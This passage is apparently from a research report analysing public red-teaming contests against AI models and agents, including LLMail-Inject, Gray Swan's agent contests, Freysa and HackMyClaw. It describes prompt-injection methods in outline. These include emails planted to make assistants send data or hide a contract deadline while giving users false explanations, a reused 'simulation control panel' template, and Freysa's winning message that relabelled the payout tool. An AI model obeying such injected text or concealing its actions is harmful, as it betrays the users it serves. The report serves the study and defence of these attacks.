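score = (1,050 − 50k + b) × 0.85^n

Here k is the number of scored conversations the team held with that defence, b is a bonus for breaking it early, and n is the number of teams that have broken it so far. The term 1,050 − 50k cannot fall below zero. After the opening days of the contest, the bonus was 200 points for the first team, 100 for the second and 50 for the third.

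Suppose a team needs five conversations to break a defence that nobody else has broken. The team scores (1,050 − 250 + 200) × 0.85 = 850 points. If ten teams have already broken the defence, it scores only 800 × 0.85^11, or about 134 points, for the same five conversations. The rule therefore gives good attackers a reason to target unbroken defences. It also discourages sharing, because a team's score falls each time another team breaks the same defence. In the first case, a second team's success would reduce the first team's score from 850 to about 723 points.

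Tensor Trust initially had the opposite effect. Soon after the launch, Toyer and colleagues noticed that leading players were reusing attacks against lower-ranked accounts with weak defences. They divided players into three ranks by balance and at first banned the top rank from attacking the bottom one, but found that this discouraged the best players from inventing interesting attacks. They then allowed attacks on lower ranks with a handicap that varied by account, such as a ban on vowels. The attacks became more varied, but some of that variety came from the handicaps themselves.

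Players' choice of opponents can change the overall success rate of attacks even if no player or defence changes. Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time against a weak account and 1% of the time against a strong one. If players send 90% of their attacks to the weak account and the rest to the strong one, the overall success rate is 45.1%. If a new scoring rule leads them to send 90% to the strong account instead, the rate falls to 5.9%.

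Instructions can affect results as well. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, rewrote instructions from five real red-teaming exercises in 45 versions, gave them to the same automated attacker and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Including examples was associated with higher success rates, and defining the harm explicitly with lower ones. The simulations left rewards out of the comparison, so they don't measure how much a scoring rule changes what people do. Toyer and colleagues' account of their rank system is more direct evidence of that, but they changed the rules of a live game and had no comparison group.

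### Rating players and models from the same games

A player who beats ten weak defences may be less skilled than one who beats two strong ones. In chess, Elo ratings address a similar problem by raising a player's rating more for a win against a strong opponent than for a win against a weak one. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) applied this idea to jailbreaking. In its first game, Bad Words, players tried to make a model say a particular forbidden word. They did not write defences, but every round still produced evidence about both the player's skill and the model's resistance.

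LMSYS, the group that ran the model-comparison site Chatbot Arena, gave separate ratings to players, models and words. If the player's rating is a, the model's is m and the word's is w, the predicted chance that the player wins is:

P(player wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − m − w))

A player rated 2 who faces a model rated 1 and a word rated 1 has a 50% chance of winning. With a harder word, rated 2, her chance falls to 27%. After each round, the system moves all three ratings by a fixed fraction of the difference between the result and the prediction. If that fraction is 0.1 and she wins the harder round, her rating rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.27), or 0.073, and the ratings of the model and the word fall by the same amount. If she loses, the ratings move by only 0.027 in the other direction, because a loss was the more likely result.

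Rating models and words separately takes less data than rating every combination. With 20 models and 100 words, the system estimates 120 ratings for its opponents instead of 2,000. The saving depends on assuming that the model's difficulty and the word's difficulty add up. If one model is unusually strict about one word, the formula spreads the effect across that model's results with all words and that word's results with all models.

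Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 1 to every player's rating and every model's rating leaves all predictions unchanged. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil add a penalty for large ratings, partly so that the calculation has a single solution. They also distinguish a version that fits all past games together from one that updates as games arrive. RedTeam Arena uses the updating version, whose ratings can change as players learn but never settle on final values, even if nobody's ability changes.

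A single rating also cannot describe different styles. Suppose one player always beats model A and never beats model B, while another does the opposite. If every pairing plays the same number of games, the best-fitting ratings are equal, so the formula predicts a 50% chance of winning in all four pairings, when the actual chance is either 0% or 100%. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) discusses this weakness and cites a study in which the statistical model behind Elo poorly fitted the results of about 200 chess programs. The problem may be worse with jailbreaks, since a trick can depend on a quirk of one model family.

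*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that redundant entries can also distort Elo ratings. If an arena adds ten slightly different versions of one model, a player who knows a trick that works on that family can beat all ten and climb the ranking without learning anything new.

LMSYS argued that a model which players persuade easily is more controllable, which can be good or bad depending on its use, so it did not treat a low model rating as a defect. A rating from Bad Words is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would reveal a password or help with a crime.

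### Learning from both sides

When a success rate rises, the attacks may have improved or the defences weakened. Researchers can distinguish these by keeping one side fixed. The Tensor Trust data include the time of every attack and defence, so a researcher could replay attacks from the ninth week against defences from the first, if the same version of the model is still available. If the later attacks work better than the early ones against those defences, the attacks have improved.

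The SaTML contest did not let defenders change anything after the attack phase began, so attackers could take their time studying each defence. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that attackers could keep trying until they got past a filter that nobody could update. A company that watches its logs can respond, as Tensor Trust players did, but it may notice an attack only after losing the secret.

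Automated contests show how much a result can depend on the attacker's method. *ASTRA* (2025) reports two rounds of a tournament in which an automated attacker faced systems built by defending teams. In the first round, the attacker succeeded against one team's system 22% of the time, which suggested a fairly strong defence. After the attacker's developers redesigned it, the rate rose to over 90% in the second round. The comparison is imperfect because the developers had to match anonymous teams across rounds by the wording of their refusals, and the defences may also have changed.

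Blocked attacks can also be informative. *ACEA* (2026) describes an automated arena that generates the model's reply even when the defence blocks the attack, then scores the reply without delivering it. An attack that would have produced serious harm therefore scores higher than a weak one, even though the defence stopped both. The SaTML data allow a similar analysis because they record each reply before and after every filter. Researchers can find conversations in which the model revealed the secret and only a filter kept it from the attacker.

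Developers can use such records to train models. In the contest behind *Adversarial Arena*, ten university teams built attacking or defending bots and produced 19,683 conversations about cybersecurity. The organisers used these conversations to fine-tune an open-source model. Varied and difficult attacks are useful for training even if they are much more common in the data than in ordinary use.

The same mixture makes the data a poor guide to how often a current product fails. A hotel, for example, cannot use the 4% from SaTML as the failure rate of its own chatbot, because its model, filters and visitors are different, and few visitors will practise on a copy first. To estimate that rate, the hotel would have to attack its deployed chatbot and record how many attempts people made.

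## Open competitions against many models

When the same players attack many models under the same rules, organisers can compare the models as well as collect attacks. Schulhoff and colleagues ran an early contest of this kind, HackAPrompt, in 2023. A program checked each reply for the required phrase or key, and players succeeded against all three models. In the same year, DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, hosted the Generative Red Team Challenge, in which visitors attacked several companies' models. Stormrae (2026), a company that runs its own contests, puts the attendance at roughly 2,500.

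Later contests gave the models tools, so a successful attack could make a model take an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### LLMail-Inject

In LLMail-Inject, the attacker writes an email to a simulated victim. The victim then asks an assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about it. The attacker wins if the assistant reads the planted email and, without the victim's permission, sends a message with specified content to a specified address.

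Attackers could not see the assistant's replies. They knew how each defence worked, but not the system prompt or the exact name of the email tool. After each submission the website showed them which stages their email had passed, and there was no penalty for failing.

At level 1 the assistant read the two latest emails, including the attacker's, and at level 2 it read the ten latest. At levels 3 and 4 it searched the mailbox for a topic and read the ten most relevant emails, so the attacker also had to write something the search would find. Level 4 also required the assistant to copy a profit forecast from another email into the outgoing message.

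Abdelnabi and colleagues combined each level with one of two models from 2024, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, and one of five defences:

- a Microsoft text classifier, trained to recognise prompt injections;
- spotlighting, which marks the emails and tells the model not to follow instructions inside the marks;
- TaskTracker, which compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, to detect a change of task;
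- an LLM judge, a language model with instructions to flag injections;
- all of these at once.

The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams. The search delivered about 362,000 of them to the assistant, and the detectors flagged roughly half. The organisers also recorded what the assistant did with flagged emails, which makes it possible to follow both groups:

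| Stage | Emails that evaded detection | Emails that a defence detected |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the assistant | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address was correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was also correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 emails at the bottom of the first column succeeded, or 0.8% of attempts. The detectors stopped about 88% of the emails that would otherwise have succeeded. This probably understates the detectors' effect, since without them attackers would not have needed to disguise anything.

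Detected emails triggered the tool in 19% of cases, compared with 4% of undetected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which the wording that makes an attack work also makes it easier to detect. Part of the gap may instead come from spotlighting. This defense does not flag emails, so every email sent against it alone counts as undetected. Phi-3 with spotlighting also almost never called the tool when it had more than two emails to read, and the researchers suspect that the formatting confused the model.

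The defences differed in how many teams beat them and how long that took:

| Defence | Teams that succeeded at level 4 against GPT-4o-mini | Average submissions before a team's first success, all levels | Working attacks detected in a later replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
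| All at once | 16.6% | – | – |

The LLM judge detected 99.4% of the attacks that had triggered the tool, yet almost a third of the teams got past it, because a team can keep changing its email until it finds one of the few that the judge misses. The average of 506 submissions excludes teams that never succeeded, and the number varied widely between teams, with a standard deviation of 948.

A second phase in March and April 2025 brought 90,916 more submissions, and 839 people took part across the two phases. The organisers updated the classifier and TaskTracker, rewrote the judge's instructions, and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. After these changes, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were combined. The organisers made the changes together, so they cannot tell which helped most. The attacks had also improved, since the old classifier detected only 42.5% of the second phase's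 working attacks.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the contest's attacks on models that had not taken part. The attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on a Meta model trained specifically to resist injection, and 23% on GPT-5. The Meta model had failed less than 5% of the time on earlier tests, which relied on a few fixed templates. The attacks also transferred to other tasks on GPT-4o: 37% worked when the model acted as a coding agent analysing a data file, and paraphrased versions made it delete calendar entries 45% of the time.

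### Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest

Gray Swan's contest, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, varied the models and the tasks, whereas LLMail-Inject varied the defences around a single task. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from eight companies. According to Gray Swan (2025), they made 1.8 million attempts, succeeded 62,000 times and won $171,800.

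The organisers wrote 44 deployment settings, each with an agent, simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and criteria for success. In one, the attacker had to get a medical assistant to open another patient's records. In another, the attacker had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun, although the agent had been told that its user was 14. The goals fell into four groups: breaching confidentiality, adopting objectives that conflict with the agent's rules, producing prohibited content and taking prohibited actions.

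An AI judge gave the first verdict, and players could appeal to human experts at the British and American government AI institutes.

Players broke every model in every setting. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. The gap was wider for prohibited actions, where indirect injections succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct ones 4.2%. Players chose their own route and not every setting offered the same opportunities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding an instruction in a document. But the results are consistent with agents giving more weight to tool outputs than to users' messages.

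The paper's average success rate over all categories is 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%. Gray Swan gives rates between 1.47% and 6.49% for individual models, and Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. These figures cannot all have the same denominator. The paper divides by user sessions. If it also weighted every setting equally, its average would be higher whenever players spent most of their attempts on difficult settings.

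### Breaking within 10 to 100 queries

The organisers then turned the successful attacks into a benchmark. They rechecked the winning submissions with a stricter AI judge and sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and behaviour (the violation that a setting asks for). This produced 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840 across 22 models and 44 behaviours, so almost every combination must have supplied all five.

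With one query per behaviour, these attacks made the 19 models tested violate their policies on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten queries, the rate approached 100% for most models, and with 100 queries, nearly all models failed on nearly every behaviour.

A model can resist most of the attacks in the collection and still break quickly. If 5% of the stored attacks for one behaviour work on it, an attacker who draws them at random has about a 40% chance of at least one success in ten queries and a 99.4% chance in a hundred. If 30% work, the chance in ten queries is 97%.

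The benchmark holds about 107 attacks per behaviour, so a hundred queries use nearly all of them. Among a hundred attacks that had each already worked on some agent, at least one almost always worked on the agent under test. A beginner without such a collection could need far more than a hundred messages, while an attacker who studies the agent's replies could need fewer.

Some of the attacks had been developed against the same models that the researchers tested, which made them more likely to succeed. But the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. All these models are now old, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate those of current models.

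### Attacks the user does not notice

Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest in late 2025, described in a March 2026 paper, in which attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. Users usually read an agent's final answer, not the log of its actions. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant obeys, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

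The 41 scenarios covered three kinds of agent:

- 18 involved agents with tools for shopping, health care, finance, home automation and similar work;
- 15 involved coding agents, with the attack in a code comment, a configuration file or a description of proposed changes;
- 8 involved agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, with the attack in an advertisement or sidebar.

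In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to satisfy two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the specified harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included how well it hid the attack. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

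Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000. Excluding duplicates, they made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and submitted 67,634 of them for judgement. They succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The main results cover 37 scenarios, because the organisers left out the four from a trial round.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attempt success rate, with 8.5% of attacks against it succeeding, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 4.8% for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model. But even Claude Opus 4.5 had a break rate of 35%, meaning that at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 failed in every scenario they faced.

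Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from records of real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training. The order differed between models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer, almost twice the rate when it used tools.

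Having two judges also makes it possible to measure obeying an attack separately from hiding it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its reply also satisfied the judge that assessed replies. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply satisfied that judge about 24% of the time. In the other cases, its reply gave the user some sign of trouble or failed another of the scenario's criteria.

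More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation across the 13 models between attack success rates and scores on a test of scientific knowledge (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same test score, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. The 2025 contest had similar results. The company that trained a model appears to affect how well it resists attacks more than the model's general ability does.

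### Which attacks transferred

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on the 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a strong model worked widely, while those that had beaten a weak one rarely worked on a strong one:

| Model on which the attack was found | Success on other models |
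|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Claude Opus 4.5, over 10% on all others |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The 2025 contest had the same pattern, and models from one developer tended to share weaknesses. According to Zou, attacks in that contest transferred between models 15% to 50% of the time.

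Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Differences between scenarios could also explain why such attacks transfer well. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied only 44 attacks, all from the minority of scenarios in which anyone had beaten it. If those scenarios are easy for attackers on every model, the attacks will transfer well even if their wording is ordinary. Comparing attacks from strong and weak models within the same scenario would distinguish between the two explanations.

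The overall figures also need correcting. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of the benchmark, about 67 attacks, but the benchmark includes 44 attacks that players originally found on that model. At least half of these worked again, so they account for at least 22 of the 67. Attacks found on other models therefore succeeded against it at most 1.7% of the time. The benchmark also contains 344 attacks found on Gemini 2.5 Pro and many found on other weak models, which lowers the average failure rates of strong models, because most of the attacks being averaged are ones they had never been vulnerable to.

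A few attack templates worked across many scenarios and models. One participant wrote the largest group, 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. These attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other templates that worked on several models also came from one participant each. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when such templates appeared.

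A player who carries one template through twenty scenarios adds twenty successes to the contest's totals but only one technique. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly constant pace until the end, but reused templates could produce that pace even if players had found most of the weak points. A Good–Turing estimate based on techniques would be a better guide to how much remained to be found.

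### The rounds of 2026

Published attacks become less useful as developers train models to resist them, so Gray Swan repeats the contest with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

Benchmarks derived from Gray Swan's contests now show lower failure rates for the best models. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports results for 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Claude Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 3.0% of the time, so successes against Claude Opus 5 probably clustered on a few weak points.

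Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks reveals little about how it would fare against an opponent who invents new ones. OpenAI recreated the late-2025 contest and used GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models, against GPT-5.1. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI ran this test itself, and the effort was unequal. The company used as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest runs of this kind, whereas the contest's players had split a few weeks among 13 models.

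Even so, the result weakens Dziemian and colleagues' claim that their figures are an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. Their reason is that players could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers often lack that knowledge, but they may have more skill, time or computing power than the players did.

The largest contest so far, Gray Swan's IPI Black, began in October 2026. It offers $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection, with new scenarios every week until 2 November (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsor it. In its November report on its Beam model, Reflection confirms that Beam is one of the targets but gives no results.

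IPI Black may produce lower success rates than the earlier contest because of safeguards outside the models. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the public platform offers only model versions with guardrails, and the Beam report describes the targets as production systems. In the earlier contest, Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off their separate filters so that players attacked only the models.

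### Errors in judging

In most of the Gray Swan scenarios from late 2025, a program checked whether the harmful action had happened. A lenient language-model judge could therefore pass an obvious attack as a hidden one, but could not cause an attack to count if the action never happened. There was less protection against wrongly rejecting successful attacks. A reply had to score above 7 on every criterion, and the organisers took that threshold from earlier contests without testing it on the new data.

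In the 2025 contest, players had a reason to appeal to the human experts when the AI judge wrongly rejected an attack, but no reason to report one it wrongly accepted. Mistakes in the players' favour are therefore more likely to remain in the total of 62,000. The organisers used a stricter second judge to remove some of them from the benchmark, but not from the contest's results.

Chance is another source of error. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack once on each model, and many successful attacks failed when they repeated them on the same model. They recommend running each attack several times in future, which would raise the cost of a contest with 271,588 attempts.

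### Who plays, and which targets they choose

Nobody selected the players to represent real attackers. Fredrikson told Kahn that the best player on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer at a games company who started because he enjoyed watching models fail, and earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges. Gray Swan has since hired him. Players like these know the popular techniques well and share them, but they may put less effort into a tedious attack than a thief who expects a large return.

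In the late-2025 contest, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions and successes. Its results therefore mainly show what a few dozen practised people can do.

The number of participants also fell, from almost 2,000 in the spring of 2025 to 464. Fredrikson says attacks on agents require more technical knowledge than attacks on chatbots, and fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. The smaller prize fund may explain as much of the drop, since both contests offered about $86 per participant.

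Players also choose their targets, and a ranking by total successes rewards those who choose weak ones. Dziemian and colleagues gave the models random names for each participant so that nobody could pick one by reputation. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 people, and the number of people was not clearly related to the success rate. But Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000. Players apparently tried both and made more attempts on the one where they succeeded more often.

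The date a model joins also matters. OpenAI's o3 entered the 2025 contest late, when players already had attacks that worked on other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its failure rate.

Abdelnabi and colleagues addressed uneven effort by counting teams instead of submissions, so a team that sent 2,000 emails to one level has the same weight in their team success rate as a team that sent 20. Teams still chose which levels to attempt, but the order of the defences stayed similar when the researchers looked only at teams that had solved several levels. Rankings from these contests are therefore more trustworthy than the rates. Dziemian and colleagues likewise defend their ranking of models but warn against using the rates to measure security in deployment.

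### Sponsors and withheld data

The companies whose models compete also help pay for the contests. Anthropic proposed the late-2025 contest and commented on its design and on the paper, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and employees of both companies and of OpenAI co-wrote the paper. Anthropic's models were then the most resistant. Forbes lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among Gray Swan's customers, and notes that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan also uses the players' attacks to train products it sells.

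None of this is evidence that anyone altered a result, and some features of the contests make doing so harder. Players did not know which model they were attacking, programs judged most of the actions, and two government institutes received the full data. One of them, the American CAISI, took part in the research. In a post by NIST, its parent agency, CAISI endorses such contests as a way to assess security under adversarial pressure. LLMail-Inject is a more direct example of an organiser publishing an unwelcome result. Microsoft researchers led the contest, and Microsoft's own classifier was the weakest detector.

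Gray Swan (2026) states that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. That statement accompanied a new set of public benchmarks. It doesn't show whether the contests, which the laboratories sponsor, are free of conflicts of interest.

Access to the data gives participating laboratories a subtler advantage. After the late-2025 contest, each received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. A laboratory can train its next model on these attacks, and that model may resist similar attacks better than a model from a company that received no data. New scenarios in each round reduce this advantage, though an attack template that works in 21 scenarios may well work in the next one.

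Outside researchers received much less. Dziemian and colleagues published the test environment and 95 attacks on the open-weight model Qwen, chosen because they worked on no closed model, and offer to run the full benchmark on request. The 2025 organisers likewise planned to keep a private leaderboard. They want to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on the test. Outsiders therefore cannot check the judges' verdicts on the most important successes, and anyone training a defence on the 95 public attacks would be using those least likely to work against a leading model.

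Abdelnabi and colleagues, by contrast, released all their attacks, along with the code and every defence except Microsoft's classifier, for which they published the verdicts. They accept that the collection could help attackers as well as defenders. In their follow-up, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks from a summary of the contest's techniques, without any feedback from its targets. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

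## Public challenges to break one live agent

Some organisers put a single agent online, offer a prize and invite anyone to attack it. Published figures exist for three such challenges: Freysa in 2024, and HackMyClaw and King Arthur in 2026. They are simpler than the contests with many models, but their results are harder to interpret. In HackMyClaw, and probably in Freysa, the agent had already read other people's attacks by the time later attackers reached it.

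### Freysa

Freysa opened on 22 November 2024. In this game, people paid in ether, a cryptocurrency, to message an agent that had a pot of money. The agent had one tool for approving a transfer, another for rejecting it, and an instruction in its system prompt never to approve one. If it called the approval tool anyway, the sender of the latest message received the whole pot and the game ended.

The Freysa challenge lasted about a week. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 195 players sent 482 messages before one, p0pular.eth, won $47,316.05. Willison values the prize at around $45,000. The winner received ether, so the dollar value depends on the exchange rate.

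Willison approves of the game's public system prompt and source code because he distrusts challenges built around a hidden prompt. The Decoder reports that the smart contract, the blockchain program that handled the money, was also public. Players could therefore check the rules before paying and set up a copy of the agent to practise on.

Many of the losing messages asked the agent to make an exception. One player posed as a security auditor, and another argued that approving the transfer would build trust between humans and AI. The winning message instead announced a new session, described the approval tool as the one for accepting incoming money, and offered a $100 donation. The agent called the tool to accept the donation, and the software paid out the pot.

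An order never to send money doesn't protect the funds if the model mistakes an outgoing payment for an incoming one. The software treated any call to the tool as permission to pay, without checking what the model took the call to mean. Starlog's *Freysa*, a second-hand account of the project's documentation, describes no human approval or filter between the agent's decision and the payment. APort Vault, a later payment game, put a policy check at that point.

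Starlog also has the best available evidence on whether players affected each other's attempts. The model's context, the text it reads before answering, reportedly had room for more than 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) and included at least ten earlier user messages. All players wrote in one global chat, so the agent probably read other people's failed attempts before answering the next one, which would make Freysa a shared-state target. But Starlog relies on documentation with few technical details and does not show the code that assembled the context.

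Announcing a new session set up the donation. If the earlier messages were in the model's context, the announcement may also have given the model a reason to disregard the refusals it had just written to other players.

### Paying for each message

The first message to Freysa cost $10, and each message raised the price of the next by 0.78%, up to a maximum of $4,500. The pot received 70% of every fee. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* gives the final price as $449.22, while Willison gives $444.36.

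A player breaks even on average if her chance of winning, multiplied by the prize, equals the price of the message. For the last message, the chance she needed was:

449.22 ÷ 47,316.05 ≈ 0.95%

The chance of winning that a player needed to break even rose much more slowly than the message fee. Starlog reports a starting pot of $3,000, so the first player, who paid $10, needed a 0.33% chance. If each fee is 0.78% higher than the one before, the total of all past fees approaches 1 ÷ 0.0078, or about 128 times the current fee. 70% of that total goes into the pot, about 90 times the current fee, so the break-even chance approaches 1 ÷ 90, or 1.1%. After nearly 800 messages, the fee would have reached its maximum while the pot kept growing, so the break-even chance would have started to fall.

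A player with a copy of the agent could estimate her chance before paying. If an attack worked on the copy in 5 of 100 trials and the real agent behaved the same way, sending that attack as the last message would have been worth 0.05 × $47,316, or about $2,366, for a fee of $449. Only the paid message would appear in the game's records, so the 482 messages may represent many more attempts, and one success in 482 (0.21%) may overstate how often an untested idea worked.

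Fees also discourage long conversations. A player who wanted to send 20 messages, starting at the final price of $449.22, would have had to pay about $9,700, even if no one else's messages raised the price in between. The average player sent 2.5 messages.

The organisers lowered the maximum fee to $20 for a second game. The agent said, in answers that its developers passed on to The Block, that the cost of the first game had scared many people away. A player won the second game in a similar way and received $12,920.08. At a fee of $20, a 0.15% chance of winning would have been enough to break even. In a third game, with a maximum fee of $200, players had five messages to make the agent declare its love, and the winner received $20,843.04. A high fee removes careless attempts, but it also excludes able attackers who can't afford to lose several hundred dollars.

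Freysa's rules for a game without a winner also gave early players a reason to hope that later ones would keep paying and failing, and little reason to help them. According to Starlog, a timer would start after 1,500 messages, and the game would end if an hour then passed without a new one. The last sender would receive 10% of the pot, and all players would divide the rest according to how many messages they had sent. A message that cost $10 at the start would therefore earn the same share as one that cost $4,500 near the end. A player won long before the timer could start.

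### HackMyClaw

HackMyClaw, which began in February 2026, was free to enter. Attackers emailed Fiu, an assistant that ran on OpenClaw, software for operating a personal AI agent. Fiu used Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. To win, an attacker had to obtain the contents of secrets.env, a file of credentials.

The organiser, Fernando Irarrázaval, protected the file with about 15 lines of instructions. He told the agent never to reveal, quote or paraphrase it, and not to change its own files, run commands or send data elsewhere because of anything in an email. According to hackmyclaw's *Get Your Claws On The Secrets* (2026), he added no other special protection. He put up $100 of the prize himself, and sponsors had raised the total to $1,000 by 26 February.

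Nobody obtained the file. Irarrázaval's *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, dated 20 February, reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders after three days. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) gives a later total of 6,000 attempts. The two totals are consistent because the challenge was still open on 26 February, when the prize rose. Between the two accounts, the organiser's spending on the model rose from $200 to $500. All the counts are round numbers, and someone who wrote from several addresses may be counted more than once.

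The attackers sent fake emergencies, compliance audits and a message supposedly from the agent's future self. Several wrote in French, Spanish or Italian, and one sent 20 variations in four minutes. Irarrázaval found that plain orders to ignore the instructions failed immediately. He judged that fake support tickets and impersonated authorities came closer to working, but he doesn't explain how he measured that.

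### How the crowd changed the agent

After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began to skip emails because they looked like more prompt injection. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise". Some senders had given it another clue by congratulating it on reaching the top of Hacker News, the discussion site where Irarrázaval had announced the challenge. Fiu replied to one of them that such congratulations could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets.

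People who wrote in the first hour therefore attacked a different target from those who wrote on the third day, although the model and the 15 lines of instructions were the same. The later senders had to get past an agent that had correctly inferred that strangers were testing it, a warning that an ordinary assistant doesn't have when a thief writes to it.

Irarrázaval restarted the agent several times to stop it from skipping emails. A restart clears the current conversation but may leave the agent's memory files in place. According to IronCore Labs' *prompt laundering*, OpenClaw loads the current and previous day's memory files at the start of each new session, and the agent may search older files if it has a reason to. Irarrázaval doesn't mention deleting these files. If he kept them, the restarted agent could have read its own note about the security exercise and become suspicious again.

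Memory can also help attackers. IronCore Labs, which sells security products, found that OpenClaw could save suspicious outside text in its memory files without the warning that had accompanied it. An agent that later reads the file may trust the text more than it did in the original email. One attacker's false claim could then help a later attacker, as with the hotel's supposed night manager, but Irarrázaval reports no such case.

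The agent's schedule may also have helped it. It checked its mail every hour at first and later every three hours, to save money. Four thousand emails in three days is about 56 an hour, so each check could bring in between 50 and 200 new messages. *LivePI* (2026), a set of tests for agents that read untrusted material, shows how emails can reach the model together. In its example, a user asks an OpenClaw agent to check and answer its five latest emails, and the software passes their text to the model as the result of a tool call. If Fiu read its mail in similar batches, a carefully written support ticket might have reached the model alongside dozens of crude demands for the same file.

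The crude demands would make the ticket easier to recognise. Suppose its wording is five times as common in attacks as in honest mail. In an ordinary inbox, where 1% of emails are attacks, the chance that the ticket is an attack is:

(0.01 × 5) ÷ (0.01 × 5 + 0.99) ≈ 4.8%

If 99% of the emails in an inbox are attacks, the same ticket has a 99.8% chance of being one. A language model can be influenced by the surrounding emails without doing this calculation, so the attackers were, in effect, making the agent more suspicious of each other's emails.

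The challenge did not measure how the agent's suspicion would affect honest people, who also send support tickets. Irarrázaval reports no check on Fiu's usefulness like the one in the SaTML contest, so Fiu may have protected the file partly by not doing its job.

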